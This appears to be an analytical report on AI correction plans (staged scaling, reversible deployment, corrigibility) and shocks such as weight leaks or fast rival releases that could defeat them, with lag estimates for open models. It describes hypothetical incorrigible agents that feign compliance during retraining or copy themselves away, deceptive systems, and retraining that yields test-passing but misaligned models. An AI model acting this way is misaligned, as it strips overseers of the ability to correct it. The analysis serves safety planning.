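# External shocks that remove several ways of correcting AI at once

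## Staged scaling, reversible deployment and corrigibility, and what could remove all three

A correction option is a way to find and fix a mistake in an AI system before the harm is permanent. Companies that build advanced AI rely mainly on three. With staged scaling, they raise capability in limited steps, and a model must pass tests before the next step. With reversible deployment, they release a system in a way that lets them withdraw it or return to an earlier version. They also try to make systems corrigible, which means disposed to accept correction, retraining or shutdown by the people responsible for them.

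Staged scaling, reversible deployment and corrigibility each depend on conditions outside the model, such as time to run tests and control over the copies. An external shock is an event outside the model that changes those conditions. Thieves may steal the model, a rival may release one that is just as strong, a geopolitical crisis may rush a government, or a researcher may find a far cheaper way to train. The developer's own governance may also break down, which happens inside the company but still outside the model. Anyone who writes or judges a correction plan needs to know whether one such event could remove all three options at once.

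### Weights, interfaces and open release

A language model turns text into text through a very long series of multiplications and additions. The learned numbers in that calculation are its weights. During training, a program gives the model an example, measures how far its output is from the desired one, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this an enormous number of times. The finished weights are stored in a file. Anyone with that file and enough computing power can run the model or change its behavior by training it further.

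Many developers keep a model's weights on computers they control and let customers reach the model only through a chat page or a connection that other software can call. Because customers never hold the weights, the developer can watch for misuse, block an account, repair the model overnight or switch it off.

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) credits open models with supporting research, making AI more transparent, letting many outsiders probe for faults, and reducing market concentration. But *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that nobody can recall an open model after release, and that users can get round its built-in safeguards by training it a little further. UK AISI describes the options a developer had before release as "lost permanently", since copies can run on private machines where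 no one monitors them. Copies also cross borders, which is why *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats the misuse of open models as a shared international problem.

### What each option would catch

The best-documented example of staged scaling is the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the voluntary safety framework of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The policy matches capability thresholds to safeguards. One threshold covers models that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical or biological weapons. For these models, Anthropic promises filters that block dangerous answers, access controls for trusted users, rewards for outsiders who find ways past the filters, and protection against theft of the weights. Suppose a team expects its new model to be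 no better at such work than the last one, but tests show that it is much better. Staged scaling lets the team find its mistake before it releases the model or trains a stronger one on the same wrong assumption.

Staged scaling has been less tidy in practice than in principle. Anthropic first planned to test every three months, but it ran one round three days late and then lengthened the interval to six months because rushing made the tests worse. An early version of the policy also mentioned a sixfold "scaling buffer", but the company later conceded that its techniques could not predict such margins with confidence. The biggest change was to Anthropic's commitment to pause. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by GovAI, recounts that the first version committed the company to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before the next level. The February 2026 rewrite separates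 what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends to the whole industry. Anthropic writes of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". The company can still pause, but a leading example of staged scaling now makes part of its ambition depend on competitors, and this happened without an external shock.

Some mistakes show up only in use. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's approach to artificial general intelligence (AGI), gives the example of an AI agent that runs a power grid. The agent does not know that a transmission line needs maintenance, so it overloads the line, burns it out and causes an outage. No one intended harm, and a laboratory test could easily have missed the problem because the missing fact was about one particular line. The paper's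 remedies include staged deployment, which means widening a system's use gradually. If the utility had started the agent in one district, and had kept the old control software installed and its engineers in practice, the mistake would have caused an evening's outage in that district. The utility could then have switched back to the old software while it repaired the agent, and tried again. It could not have done so if it had already scrapped the software and let the engineers go.

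Corrigibility addresses a different obstacle to correction, the AI system itself. The usual definition, quoted in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), comes from a 2015 paper by Soares and colleagues: a corrigible system "cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention", even though rational agents by default have incentives to resist. They have these incentives because an agent with almost any goal will achieve less of it if someone switches the agent off or gives it another goal. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) requires that the agent shut down when asked and have no incentive to prevent or cause its own shutdown. Any agents it builds must obey the same commands, and it must do its job when it isn't being shut down.

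Suppose engineers train a customer-service agent to close complaints quickly, and it learns to close them without solving them. The engineers notice and want to retrain it. A corrigible agent lets them, and the wrong goal lasts a week. An agent with the same goal that is both incorrigible and clever might behave well during retraining and then go back to its habits, or copy itself somewhere else before retraining starts, leaving the engineers unable to correct the goal.

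*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) warns that the openness that allows a system to be corrected also lets people change its goal from one that benefits society to one that serves private interests. It therefore matters a great deal who may update the system.

### The first critical try

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022), an essay published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that developers can't rely on trial and error to align AI (get it to pursue the goals they intend) once it reaches a certain level of capability. The essay argues that a badly aligned system below that level does limited damage and its makers learn from it, but one above that level kills everyone. Alignment therefore has to be right the first time anyone runs a system above that level, which Yudkowsky calls the "first critical try". Developers can collect all sorts of information from weaker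 systems beforehand, but afterwards "we can no longer update on sufficiently catastrophic errors".

Yudkowsky adds a time limit. He estimates that two years after the leading developer can destroy the world, five others will be able to as well. The leader therefore cannot practise on weak systems forever, because someone else will build a strong one.

The three correction options are meant to turn one attempt into many. Staged scaling approaches the dangerous level in small steps, each a slightly harder version of the problem. Reversible deployment limits the harm from a failed attempt. Corrigibility keeps repair possible once the system is capable enough to obstruct it. Suppose a team has an even chance of getting a safeguard right on each try. If it can survive each failure and the tries are independent, having five tries instead of one reduces its chance of never succeeding from 1 in 2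 to 1 in 32. A team that learns from its failures should do better than that.

This arithmetic assumes that failures are visible and that what works on the weaker system also works on the stronger one. Yudkowsky doubts both. Developers have to train alignment where mistakes are survivable and then hope it holds where they aren't, and he expects many problems to appear only once mistakes are no longer survivable. One example is a system that deliberately looks well-behaved to deceive its makers. Another is a system that has a real opportunity to escape for the first time, since no earlier test shows what it would do with one.

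Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, answered the essay point by point in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He accepts that the critical try has to succeed but argues that developers can learn a lot about alignment before it. Researchers can build and study small models of deception, and developers can keep training a system as its capability gradually rises, so no step has to be large. Christiano worries instead that AI products can be valuable without any solution to alignment, so nothing forces companies to find one in time. Shah and colleagues base their approach on a similar assumption, "approximate continuity", which means that general capability will not make large sudden jumps if the inputs to AI, such as computing power and research effort, grow gradually. They do not assume that progress will be slow. If AI speeds up AI research, even small steps may come so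 fast that people have very little time to notice a problem and react.

Joe Carlsmith (2024), in *On first critical tries in AI alignment*, notes that a sip from a new bottle of water is also a critical try, because the water could contain a deadly poison, but nobody minds because the chance is tiny. People also sometimes get hard things right the first time. The moon landing worked because engineers had practised in settings that were safer and similar enough. Carlsmith thinks the core of the concern is that AI may not allow such practice. He also thinks it is worth trying to avoid some kinds of critical try altogether, by making sure that no single AI system is ever in a position to take over.

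Yudkowsky and Christiano agree about the last attempt but disagree about how much the earlier ones teach. Their disagreement matters less for a study of shocks, because an event that cuts this practice short does harm on either view. It removes the main source of safety if Christiano is right, and it makes an already bad position worse if Yudkowsky is right that the practice teaches less.

### One cause, several failures

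Having three options sounds like having two spares. Whether it is depends on what the three have in common, and safety engineers have a name for the problem. Common-mode failure is the failure of several safeguards from one shared cause. (Strictly, Electropedia's entry *common mode failure* (2014) reserves the term for parts that fail in the same manner, and the IEC, the standards body behind that dictionary, has "common cause failure" for the wider case. For AI plans, the shared cause is the part that matters.)

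The National Research Council's *Lessons Learned from the Fukushima Nuclear Accident* (2014) describes how a tsunami damaged several layers of backup at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant on 11 March 2011. When the earthquake struck, the three running reactors shut down automatically and the plant lost its outside electricity. The emergency diesel generators started within about a minute, and cooling continued. The tsunami arrived about 41 minutes after the earthquake and damaged the generators, the pumps, the panels that distribute power and some of the batteries. Five of the six units lost their main power supply within five minutes. The generators and batteries were meant to be separate safeguards, but many of them stood where the same water could reach them.

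The flood also cut off the control rooms' lights and instruments, which operators needed to notice problems. The operators of Unit 1 at first assumed that a cooling system was working, when the loss of power had shut it down. They read their emergency manual by flashlight, but it covered only accidents that began inside the plant and was written for a working control panel. Three reactor cores melted. Laura Gil's *Learning from Fukushima Daiichi*, written for the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), reports the agency's finding that operators, regulators and government had all assumed that an accident of this size was unthinkable.

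The one generator that survived belonged to Unit 6, was air-cooled, and stood above the flood level. Workers ran a cable from it to Unit 5, using equipment the plant had put in place beforehand, and finished at five the next morning. That generator kept both units supplied, which another one in the same basement as those that failed could not have done. SONE's *IAEA Fukushima Report* relays the IAEA's lesson that layers of defence need to be independent and diverse as well as numerous, so that one hazard cannot challenge them all at once.

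Dung and Mai (2025) apply the same reasoning to AI in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, using a small calculation. If ten safeguards each fail one time in ten and their failures are independent, all ten fail together one time in ten billion. If the failures are perfectly correlated, all ten fail together one time in ten, so nine of the safeguards add no protection. Real plans fall somewhere between these extremes. If a single event with a 2% chance of happening would defeat every safeguard, the chance of total failure is at least 2%, however many safeguards there are.

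Dung and Mai compared seven techniques for aligning AI against seven conditions that could make them fail. Techniques that are cheap and fit current training methods share almost all of their weaknesses, and very large or sudden advances in capability could defeat most of the seven. But the overlap was far from complete, and in some pairs one technique would often work where the other failed. The analysis is theoretical and covers training methods rather than staged scaling or product withdrawal. It makes a shared failure of the three correction options plausible but doesn't show that one exists.

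### The claim and the first objection

A single external event might defeat staged scaling, reversible deployment and corrigibility together. The simplest example is the spread of a model's weights. Anyone who obtains them can ignore the developer's stages, keep a copy the developer cannot withdraw, and retrain the model to accept correction from nobody, or only from them. Carlsmith mentions a less obvious route, in which a war, a natural disaster or some other breakdown of social order could make a grab for power more likely to succeed, and so change the incentives of many AI systems at once. Several systems that accepted correction under normal conditions might then stop accepting it at around the same time.

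A reasonable objection is that most shocks may weaken only one option. When a rival releases a strong model, the developer has less time for staged scaling, but it can still withdraw its own product, and its own model is no less likely to accept retraining. Fukushima offers some support for this objection, since the flood missed one generator and Unit 3 still had battery power for a while after the neighbouring units had lost theirs. A weakened option is also still useful, since two weeks of testing are worse than three months but much better than none.

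The claim and the objection can both be true of different shocks, and of different systems within the same shock, because a developer may keep full control of its own copy of a model but have none over someone else's. This report therefore applies the later tests to each shock separately to determine which is true.

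## Listing what a correction plan depends on

Most correction plans describe what the developer will do, such as run tests, withdraw the model if something goes wrong, and train it again. The first step in finding out whether an outside event could wreck such a plan is to list what must stay true for those actions to work. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for AI companies from an organization that tests models for dangerous abilities, asks for something similar. A company that goes ahead with a model has to explain why the risk is acceptable and name the foreseeable conditions under which its explanation "would no longer hold".

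*Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* summarizes a plan that states its conditions at the start. The plan is for a company close to building AI that can take over AI research. It assumes that the company's leaders would slow down for several months to reduce the risk, and that rivals will overtake the company within 1 to 12 months. Readers can check both assumptions before going further. The plan's authors think that a takeover by misaligned AI is arguably the most likely outcome even if both hold.

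### Four conditions

Staged scaling, reversible deployment and corrigibility depend on four conditions between them.

A correction plan depends on the developer having sole possession of the weights. Under METR's template, the company tracks every copy on every device. A single outside copy breaks this condition, and better security afterwards doesn't restore it.

The developer also needs enough lead, which is the time from the end of a model's training until someone else has equal capability. A company with no lead can still test and repair its model. But people elsewhere are already using an equally capable one, perhaps with less care, and the company may lose customers each week it spends testing.

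Capability has to rise in steps of predictable size, because tests come at intervals and the developer must guess how much a model will improve between them. Developers can set the interval by effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. METR's template suggests a quick check at every doubling. In an illustration from Anthropic, computing power and efficiency each triple in a year, so effective compute grows ninefold. That is a little over three doublings, or one check about every 16 weeks. If progress ran twice as fast, effective compute would grow 81-fold in a year and a check would be due about every 8 weeks. A developer can plan for either pace, but it is much harder to plan for a model that gains far more ability from one doubling than from the previous one, since a dangerous ability may then arrive before the test for it.

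Finally, someone must have both the authority and the will to stop. A safety team may want to halt a release but lack the authority to overrule the chief executive, and a chief executive who has that authority may be too afraid of losing customers to use it.

### Which option needs which condition

The table below uses a layout from Dung and Mai, with a row for each correction option and a column for each condition. Each cell describes what happens to the option when the condition fails. The entries are based on reasoning about how the options work, and the later tests may show that some are wrong.

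| Option | Sole possession of the weights | Enough lead | Steps of predictable size | Authority and will to stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staged scaling | Lost for outside copies | Cut short or lost | Lost for the step that was too large | Lost |
| Reversible deployment | Lost for outside copies | Weakened | Weakened | Lost |
| Corrigibility | Unreliable for outside copies | Weakened for later models | Uncertain | Unused |

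A leak of the weights undermines all three options, but only for the leaked copies. The developer can still withdraw and repair its own copy, which protects its customers, but the flawed model still exists elsewhere.

If nobody can or will stop the model, the problem is that the developer's own copies keep running. A failed test doesn't halt them unless someone acts on the result, and the earlier version stays in storage unless someone restores it. A corrigible model would accept a correction, but someone still has to make it.

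A short lead harms staged scaling most, but it also weakens the other two options. Withdrawing a product is a harder decision when customers can switch to an equally strong rival the same day. A company in a hurry may also do less to train its next model to accept correction.

An unexpectedly large jump in capability makes Yudkowsky's doubt more pressing, since corrigibility seen in weaker models may not carry over to a much stronger one. Reversible deployment is less affected, as long as someone can withdraw the model before it does permanent damage.

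The conditions also affect one another. In its policy, Anthropic promises to delay a highly capable model until it can argue strongly that the risk of catastrophe is contained, but only while it believes it has a significant lead. A rival that closes the gap would therefore end this promise, although Anthropic could still pause for other reasons.

### The example plan and its slack

All the tests use the same fictional plan. When a new model finishes training, the company spends 4 weeks testing it. Its own staff then use the model under restrictions for 6 weeks, and vetted partners use it for another 8. After these 18 weeks, the company releases it to everyone. Repairing a serious flaw takes 8 more weeks, including any repeated tests. The company keeps the previous model ready and can restore it within a day.

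The numbers are invented, but the pattern is realistic. METR's template also begins with vetted users and widens access as monitoring results come in. The one-day restoration has a precedent too, described in OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). On Thursday 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model it offered in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. By Sunday, about three days later, the company could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night, and on Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

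Restoring an old model stops the harm but does not repair the new model. Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers*, an essay on catching and fixing misaligned models, describes how a repair might go. The developer looks for the cause of a warning sign, goes back to an earlier point in fine-tuning (the later training that shapes a model's behavior), trains again from there and repeats its checks. According to the essay, each round may mean throwing away much of an expensive training run, so the repair could take longer than 8 weeks.

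Slack is the time left over once the company has done all this:

slack = lead − 18 weeks − 8 weeks × number of corrections

If slack is negative, someone else will have an equally capable model before the company finishes. The leads in this table are illustrative, not measured.

| Lead | Slack with no corrections | With one | With two | With three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 weeks | −5 | −13 | −21 | −29 |
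| 26 weeks | 8 | 0 | −8 | −16 |
| 39 weeks | 21 | 13 | 5 | −3 |
| 52 weeks | 34 | 26 | 18 | 10 |

With a six-month lead, the company has just enough time to repair one serious flaw. The AI2040 roadmap gives a range of 1 to 12 months for the lead. At one month, the company would be about 14 weeks short even if it found no flaws, while at twelve months it could make four corrections with two weeks to spare.

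A company can only estimate the lead in the formula until a rival catches up, so an outside event can suddenly change the slack without any change to the plan. Even with a long lead, a developer can't make unlimited corrections, because repeatedly retraining a model until it passes the same tests may produce one that is good at passing them but still misaligned. *Putting up Bumpers* suggests that a developer with many excellent and varied tests might be able to retrain thousands of times without this happening, while one with only two or three tests could end up with such a model after a handful of rounds.

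Even with negative slack, the company can complete every stage of its 18 weeks if the people in charge are willing to accept the consequences of a rival catching up before it finishes.

### Five questions for every shock

The same five questions apply to every event, whether it is a theft or a war.

1. Which condition fails? An event may break one condition directly and put pressure on another. It matters whose copy of the model the failure affects, since the developer may still control its own.
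2. How fast does it fail? The example company needs a day to restore its old model and 8 weeks to repair the new one. If a condition fails within hours, only measures already in place will help.
3. How would anyone notice? OpenAI needed three days to recognize a flaw in a product it was watching closely, with users sending feedback. A thief running a stolen model on private computers sends none.
4. Who could act? The answer should be a person or body with the power to do something useful. A safety team may see the danger first and have no power over the release, and a government may have the power but hear about it last.
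5. What remains? An option may survive for some copies or in a weaker form. Four weeks of testing cut to one is a loss, but that week may still catch the worst flaw.

The answers should be specific enough to test, such as "The head of security can cut off outside access within an hour, at any time of day." An answer like "The company would respond appropriately" is too vague because it could apply to any event.

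### Two common errors

People often mistakenly count safeguards as independent when they share a condition. Suppose each of the three correction options has a 1 in 10 chance of failing, independently of the others. All three would then fail together 1 time in 1,000. If there is also a 5% chance that the weights leak, and a leak defeats all three options for the copies outside, the chance of total failure for this model rises to about 5.1%. Adding a fourth safeguard that is equally reliable and also depends on the weights staying secret would lower it only to about 5.0%. Halving the chance of a leak instead would lower it to about 2.6%.

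Safeguards that work in different ways can still depend on the same condition. *Putting up Bumpers* proposes about six "largely-independent" ways of catching a misaligned model, such as examining its internal calculations, trying to provoke bad behavior and monitoring it after release. The essay says that several could fail together, and recommends that researchers build deliberately misaligned models and try to get them past the whole set. This is a good way to find shared technical weaknesses. But the essay also says that if alignment proves slow and expensive, the plan works only if competition and regulation leave developers enough time. Even if a red team found no technical weakness in any of the methods, a developer with a three-week lead over its competitors would not have time to use them properly.

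Replacing a safeguard can also swap one shared condition for another. In Dung and Mai's comparison, two methods avoided most of the technical weaknesses shared by the cheap ones. One is building AI that explains and predicts but doesn't pursue goals. The other is training AI on hard tasks that people have broken into easier pieces. Both require a lot of money or greatly reduce performance, so they depend on a developer willing to accept that for safety. A company might adopt one of them to guard against a jump in capability, then abandon it when a rival caught up.

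The other error is to treat a written promise as a capacity to act. Of the 12 company policies in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), 9 set conditions for halting a release and 8 for halting development. One of those 8 was Anthropic's, and within three months the company had replaced its commitment to pause. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an executive said that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". A correction plan that relied on the old commitment would therefore also have depended on the company's view of its competitors.

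METR's template includes a sentence promising to "restrict, withdraw, or recall" a model whose risk becomes unacceptable, which any company can copy in a minute. The template leaves blanks for the people who will be responsible for the risk and for the company's estimate of when its models will become more dangerous. It also calls for those people to have staff, money, information and computing power, which copying the text doesn't provide.

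The capacity to correct an AI is of little use unless someone decides to use it. Before OpenAI released the flattering update, some of its expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off. The company could have held the update back, but released it because other tests looked good and users in a small trial liked it. It later said this was "the wrong call".

In the example plan, the company promises to restore the previous model within a day. To check whether it could keep that promise, a reviewer would ask where the old weights are, whether there are enough computers to run them for every customer, when engineers last practised the switch, and who is allowed to order it on a Sunday night without waiting for a meeting.

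## Measuring the lead over open and rival models

The example company can only estimate its lead, but it can base the estimate on how long rivals have taken to catch up in the past. Researchers measure this lag as the time between the release of a leading model and the release of an open or rival model of equal ability. Most of their work compares open models with closed ones, whose developers keep the weights private.

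### How to compute a lag

Take an open model's score on a benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks), or on an index that combines many benchmarks. Then find the earliest closed model that scored at least as high. A GitHub user, yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, gives the calculation in one line:

gap = D − T

D is the day the open model came out, and T is the first day on which any closed model had reached its score.

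*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) applies this method to Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Kimi scores 337 on an index that puts models from several years on one scale. Moonshot published the weights on 4 November 2026. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 64 days earlier, so the lag was about two months. Kimi was still the best open model on 3 December, 93 days after Fable 5.1 reached that level.

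Both numbers are correct. Closed developers had this level of ability to themselves for 64 days. The 93 days also include the wait since the last open release, so that number grows by one every day until the next one. A correction plan needs the 64-day figure, the lag at release, because the lead ends when the rival model appears.

Researchers also count the lag from different dates. Suppose closed developers reach a certain level in January and move past it in April, and an open model reaches it in June. Raschka and yaroslavvb would count from January and get a lag of five months. Someone who counts from April would get two months.

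### The estimates so far

Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks trends in AI, estimated in October 2025 that the best open models were on average three months behind the leading models, or about 7 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. In May 2026 Epoch AI put the average gap since January at four months, or 8 points, which is roughly the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

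For the May estimate, the researchers took the best open model available on each day and looked for the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. Since the scores are uncertain, they recalculated the index many times from random samples of the test results. They counted an open model as level with a closed one if it scored higher in at least 5% of these recalculations. This rule favors open models. When the researchers required the open model to have the higher score outright, the average lag rose from four months to six.

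Other researchers measure hacking ability separately. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, uses two kinds of test. The first is a set of 70 narrow tasks, such as finding and exploiting a flaw in a program, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, did about as well on these as the best closed models from four months earlier. In the second, a model has to carry out a 32-step attack on its own against a simulated company network of about 20 machines, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far in this attack as a closed model from almost seven months earlier. The institute therefore puts the lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

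The paper treats the simulated attacks as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. They also don't show whether a model that stalls halfway lacks hacking skill or can't keep a long job on track.

AISI's December follow-up, *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), concludes that the gap has broadly held. On three new networks with stronger defences, Kimi K3.1 Pro matched a closed Anthropic model from June. Kimi's weights came out in November, so the lag was about five months. On Raschka's general index, the lag for the same model was two months.

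Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, used Epoch AI's own cybersecurity index and found in October 2026 that the best open model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, was level with the closed models of six to seven months earlier. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that GLM-5.3 scored 160, compared with 157 for GPT-5.4 from March and 162 for GPT-5.5 from April. They advise caution because some scores come from only a few tests. Barry's estimate also measures the lag as of October, but GLM-5.3 had been out for at least a month by then, so its lag at release was shorter.

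Another approach is to compare the length of the tasks that models can handle. METR measures how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes in half of its attempts. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) fits trends to METR's data and estimates that open models lag closed ones by about 4.4 months. The fitted task length doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months.

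Across 17 benchmarks, however, the gap was smallest around January 2025 and has grown since. Epoch AI's average also rose slightly, from three months to four. But yaroslavvb finds that the lag fell from almost ten months in December 2024 to between 2 and 3.5 months in 2026. The lag can also change abruptly. The ten-month figure is for DeepSeek V3, an open model from another Chinese company. Less than four weeks after V3, the same company released DeepSeek-R1, which Raschka puts 130 days behind. A developer that plans around last year's average could therefore lose several months of its expected lead to a single release.

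Chinese companies keep some of their models closed too, and researchers rarely report a separate lag for these. Epoch AI's May data allow a rough estimate for one of them, Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Max, which scored 150.2 in April 2026. GPT-5 had scored 150.0 in August 2025, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro was clearly ahead by November with 153.5. Alibaba was about eight months behind counting from GPT-5, and about five counting from Gemini 3 Pro. Moonshot released an open model on the same day as Qwen 3.6 Max, and it scored 151.6, so at least on this index, Alibaba's closed model was not ahead of the best open one.

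### One model, six lags

GLM-5.2 came out on 16 June 2026, and enough people tested it to show how much the lag depends on the test. In *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) estimated that the model was about six months behind. CAISI combines the results of many benchmarks into one rating, much like a chess rating, in which 400 extra points mean ten times the odds of solving a task. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) also found a lag of about six months in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, which tested models on programming, web research and office work. Z.ai itself placed the model between two Anthropic models, the older of which was two months old.

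| Who compared | Kind of test | Closed model of similar ability | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai, quoted by CAISI | Standard coding benchmarks | Between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 | 2 months or less |
| yaroslavvb | General index | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
| AISI | 70 narrow hacking tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| CAISI | Hacking benchmarks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| CAISI | All benchmarks combined | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
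| AISI | 32-step simulated attack | Claude Opus 4.5 | Almost 7 months |

Part of the spread comes from tuning to public benchmarks. Anyone can read the questions in a public benchmark, so a developer can train its model on similar ones. On a public set of real software problems, CAISI measured 75% for GLM-5.2 and 81% for GPT-5.5. On a private test that required rewriting small programs in another programming language, it measured 42% for GLM-5.2 and 78% for GPT-5.5. Tuning may not account for the whole difference, since the private test was also harder and left more room for the scores to differ.

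The 17 benchmarks above show the same pattern. Open models were roughly 4 to 6 months behind on the public ones and 8 to 10 months behind on those with private questions. The gap on the private benchmarks may be somewhat overstated. To keep their questions secret, testers often run open models through outside hosting companies, where a faulty setup can lower a model's score without anyone noticing.

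Long or unfamiliar tasks also tend to produce longer lags than short, familiar ones. AISI's two results for GLM-5.2 differ by almost three months, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly. A possible reason, according to the newsletter Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), is that closed models tend to be more robust than open models with similar scores, in ways that benchmarks don't capture well. Cloutier and colleagues likewise still prefer Anthropic's Fable 5 for their daily work, although the open model Kimi K3 beat it in their tests.

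Raschka notes that closed developers may have reached a given score earlier with a model they kept private, and Epoch AI gives this as one reason its estimate of the gap may be too low. This isn't really an error for a correction plan, because the conversion from lag to lead accounts for the time a model spends inside the company.

### Why the lag isn't longer

Open models lag the leading closed models by only months, even though leading closed developers have far more computing power than most developers of open models. Epoch AI's data suggest that a follower can nearly catch up with much less. Epoch estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with about one eleventh of the computing power that OpenAI used for GPT-5, though its figure for GPT-5 is speculative. Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored 148 to GPT-5's 150. A follower can use much less computing power because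 it doesn't have to find out which ideas fail. Cloutier and colleagues describe a cycle in which one company makes an advance and the others work out what it did and copy it. In their tests, open models took 8.5 months to match the first closed model trained to reason at length, but only 4.8 months to match the first one that worked reliably as an agent.

Distillation, or training a model on another model's outputs, also helps followers, but how much is disputed. Cloutier and colleagues count it among the reasons no advance stays secret. According to Interconnects, it helps Chinese companies score well on benchmarks but is "not a panacea", and new rules against it would probably not decide who is ahead.

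Interconnects also expects closed developers to pull ahead eventually, because their customers give them a stream of real work to learn from and Chinese developers of open models may run short of money. It says funding trouble would take 3 to 9 months to show in the models. A developer that wants to count on a longer lag should therefore wait until measurements show that the lag has grown.

### From lag to lead and slack

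A lag starts when a model comes out, whereas a lead starts when its training ends. The conversion adds the time in between:

lead = lag + time from the end of training to release

Companies seldom publish that time. Cloutier and colleagues give 218 days (about 31 weeks) for GPT-4. They assume that training of Anthropic's Mythos ended in mid-February 2026, 114 days (about 16 weeks) before the company released Fable. The table below uses only 8 weeks, to be cautious. It then subtracts the example plan's 18 weeks of stages and 8 weeks for each correction.

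| Lag | Lead in weeks | Slack with no corrections | With one | With two | With three | With four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 days | 17 | −1 | −9 | −17 | −25 | −33 |
| 4 months | 25 | 7 | −1 | −9 | −17 | −25 |
| 7 months | 38 | 20 | 12 | 4 | −4 | −12 |
| 10 months | 51 | 33 | 25 | 17 | 9 | 1 |

With a lag of four months, the company can finish its planned stages with seven weeks to spare, but correcting one serious flaw would put it a week behind. A seven-month lag leaves room for two corrections, and a ten-month lag leaves room for four. If open models always followed as quickly as Kimi K3.1 Pro did on Raschka's index, the company would run out of time a week before finishing its stages, even with a flawless model.

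If the assumed 8 weeks were 16, every lead would grow by 8 weeks, exactly enough for one more correction. The results also overstate the lead over a rival. That lead ends when the rival has the ability, and a rival has its new model for some time before it publishes the weights. Moonshot, for example, released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and its weights in November. If a rival publishes its weights 4 weeks after training, a lead of 25 weeks over the public is a lead of only 21 weeks over the rival.

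Which row to use depends on what could go wrong. If the company worries that its model could help hackers, the cybersecurity estimates of 4 to 7 months fit best. For a flaw that matters in ordinary office work, the general indexes fit better, though private tests suggest that they understate the lag. A careful planner would still check whether the plan works with the shortest plausible lag, because overestimating the lag could force the company to choose between skipping a repair and falling behind, while underestimating it would leave some weeks to spare.

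All four rows concern open models, but the nearest rival is usually another closed developer. According to Epoch AI's data, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a model on 5 February 2026, scoring 155.3 and 155.9, and Google passed both two weeks later with 156.6. These differences are well within the margin of error, so the companies were about level. They were close again in October, when Mantell and Stewart reported Anthropic and OpenAI tied at 169 and Google at 166. If all of them take equally long between training and release, that time cancels out and the lead is about as long as the lag. A two-week lead would leave the example company 16 weeks short before it made any corrections. But a closed rival can still withdraw and repair its own model, so losing the lead to one is less final than losing it to an open release.

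### Why waiting doesn't lengthen the lead

Releasing a model later does not necessarily extend a company's lead, even if the conversion formula counts the weeks before release. The measured lag starts at the company's release, so if the rival is working to its own schedule, a delay shortens the lag by as many weeks as it adds before release.

The time before release and the lag have to come from the same period. In the row with a four-month lag, or about 17 weeks, a company that releases its model 8 weeks after training sees an open model catch up in week 25. If the company instead follows the example plan and releases in week 18, and the rival's work doesn't depend on that release, the open model still arrives in week 25 and the measured lag shrinks to 7 weeks. A planner who added the old lag of 17 weeks to the new delay of 18 would expect a lead of 35 weeks and schedule two corrections,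 but the company wouldn't have time for even one.

Distillation is the exception because a rival that needs a model's outputs can't start copying the model until it has access to them. Releasing the model 10 weeks later could therefore delay that rival by up to 10 weeks. The delay would be smaller if the rival could make progress without the outputs or get similar ones elsewhere.

Restricting access to Claude Mythos Preview doesn't seem to have delayed open developers much. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) describe how Anthropic announced the model in April 2026 but gave access only to trusted defenders, because it could build complete cyberattacks on its own. About five months later, they found that GLM-5.3, which anyone could download, had strong abilities of the same kind. Epoch AI's index scores GLM-5.3 at 160 and Mythos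 Preview at 165. Five months is well within the range that AISI measured for models on general sale. This wasn't a clean test, though, because anyone who wanted to learn from a strong model's outputs had another source. OpenAI also began selling access to GPT-5.5, which scores 162 on the same index, in April. The defenders with access to Mythos Preview used their head start to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software.

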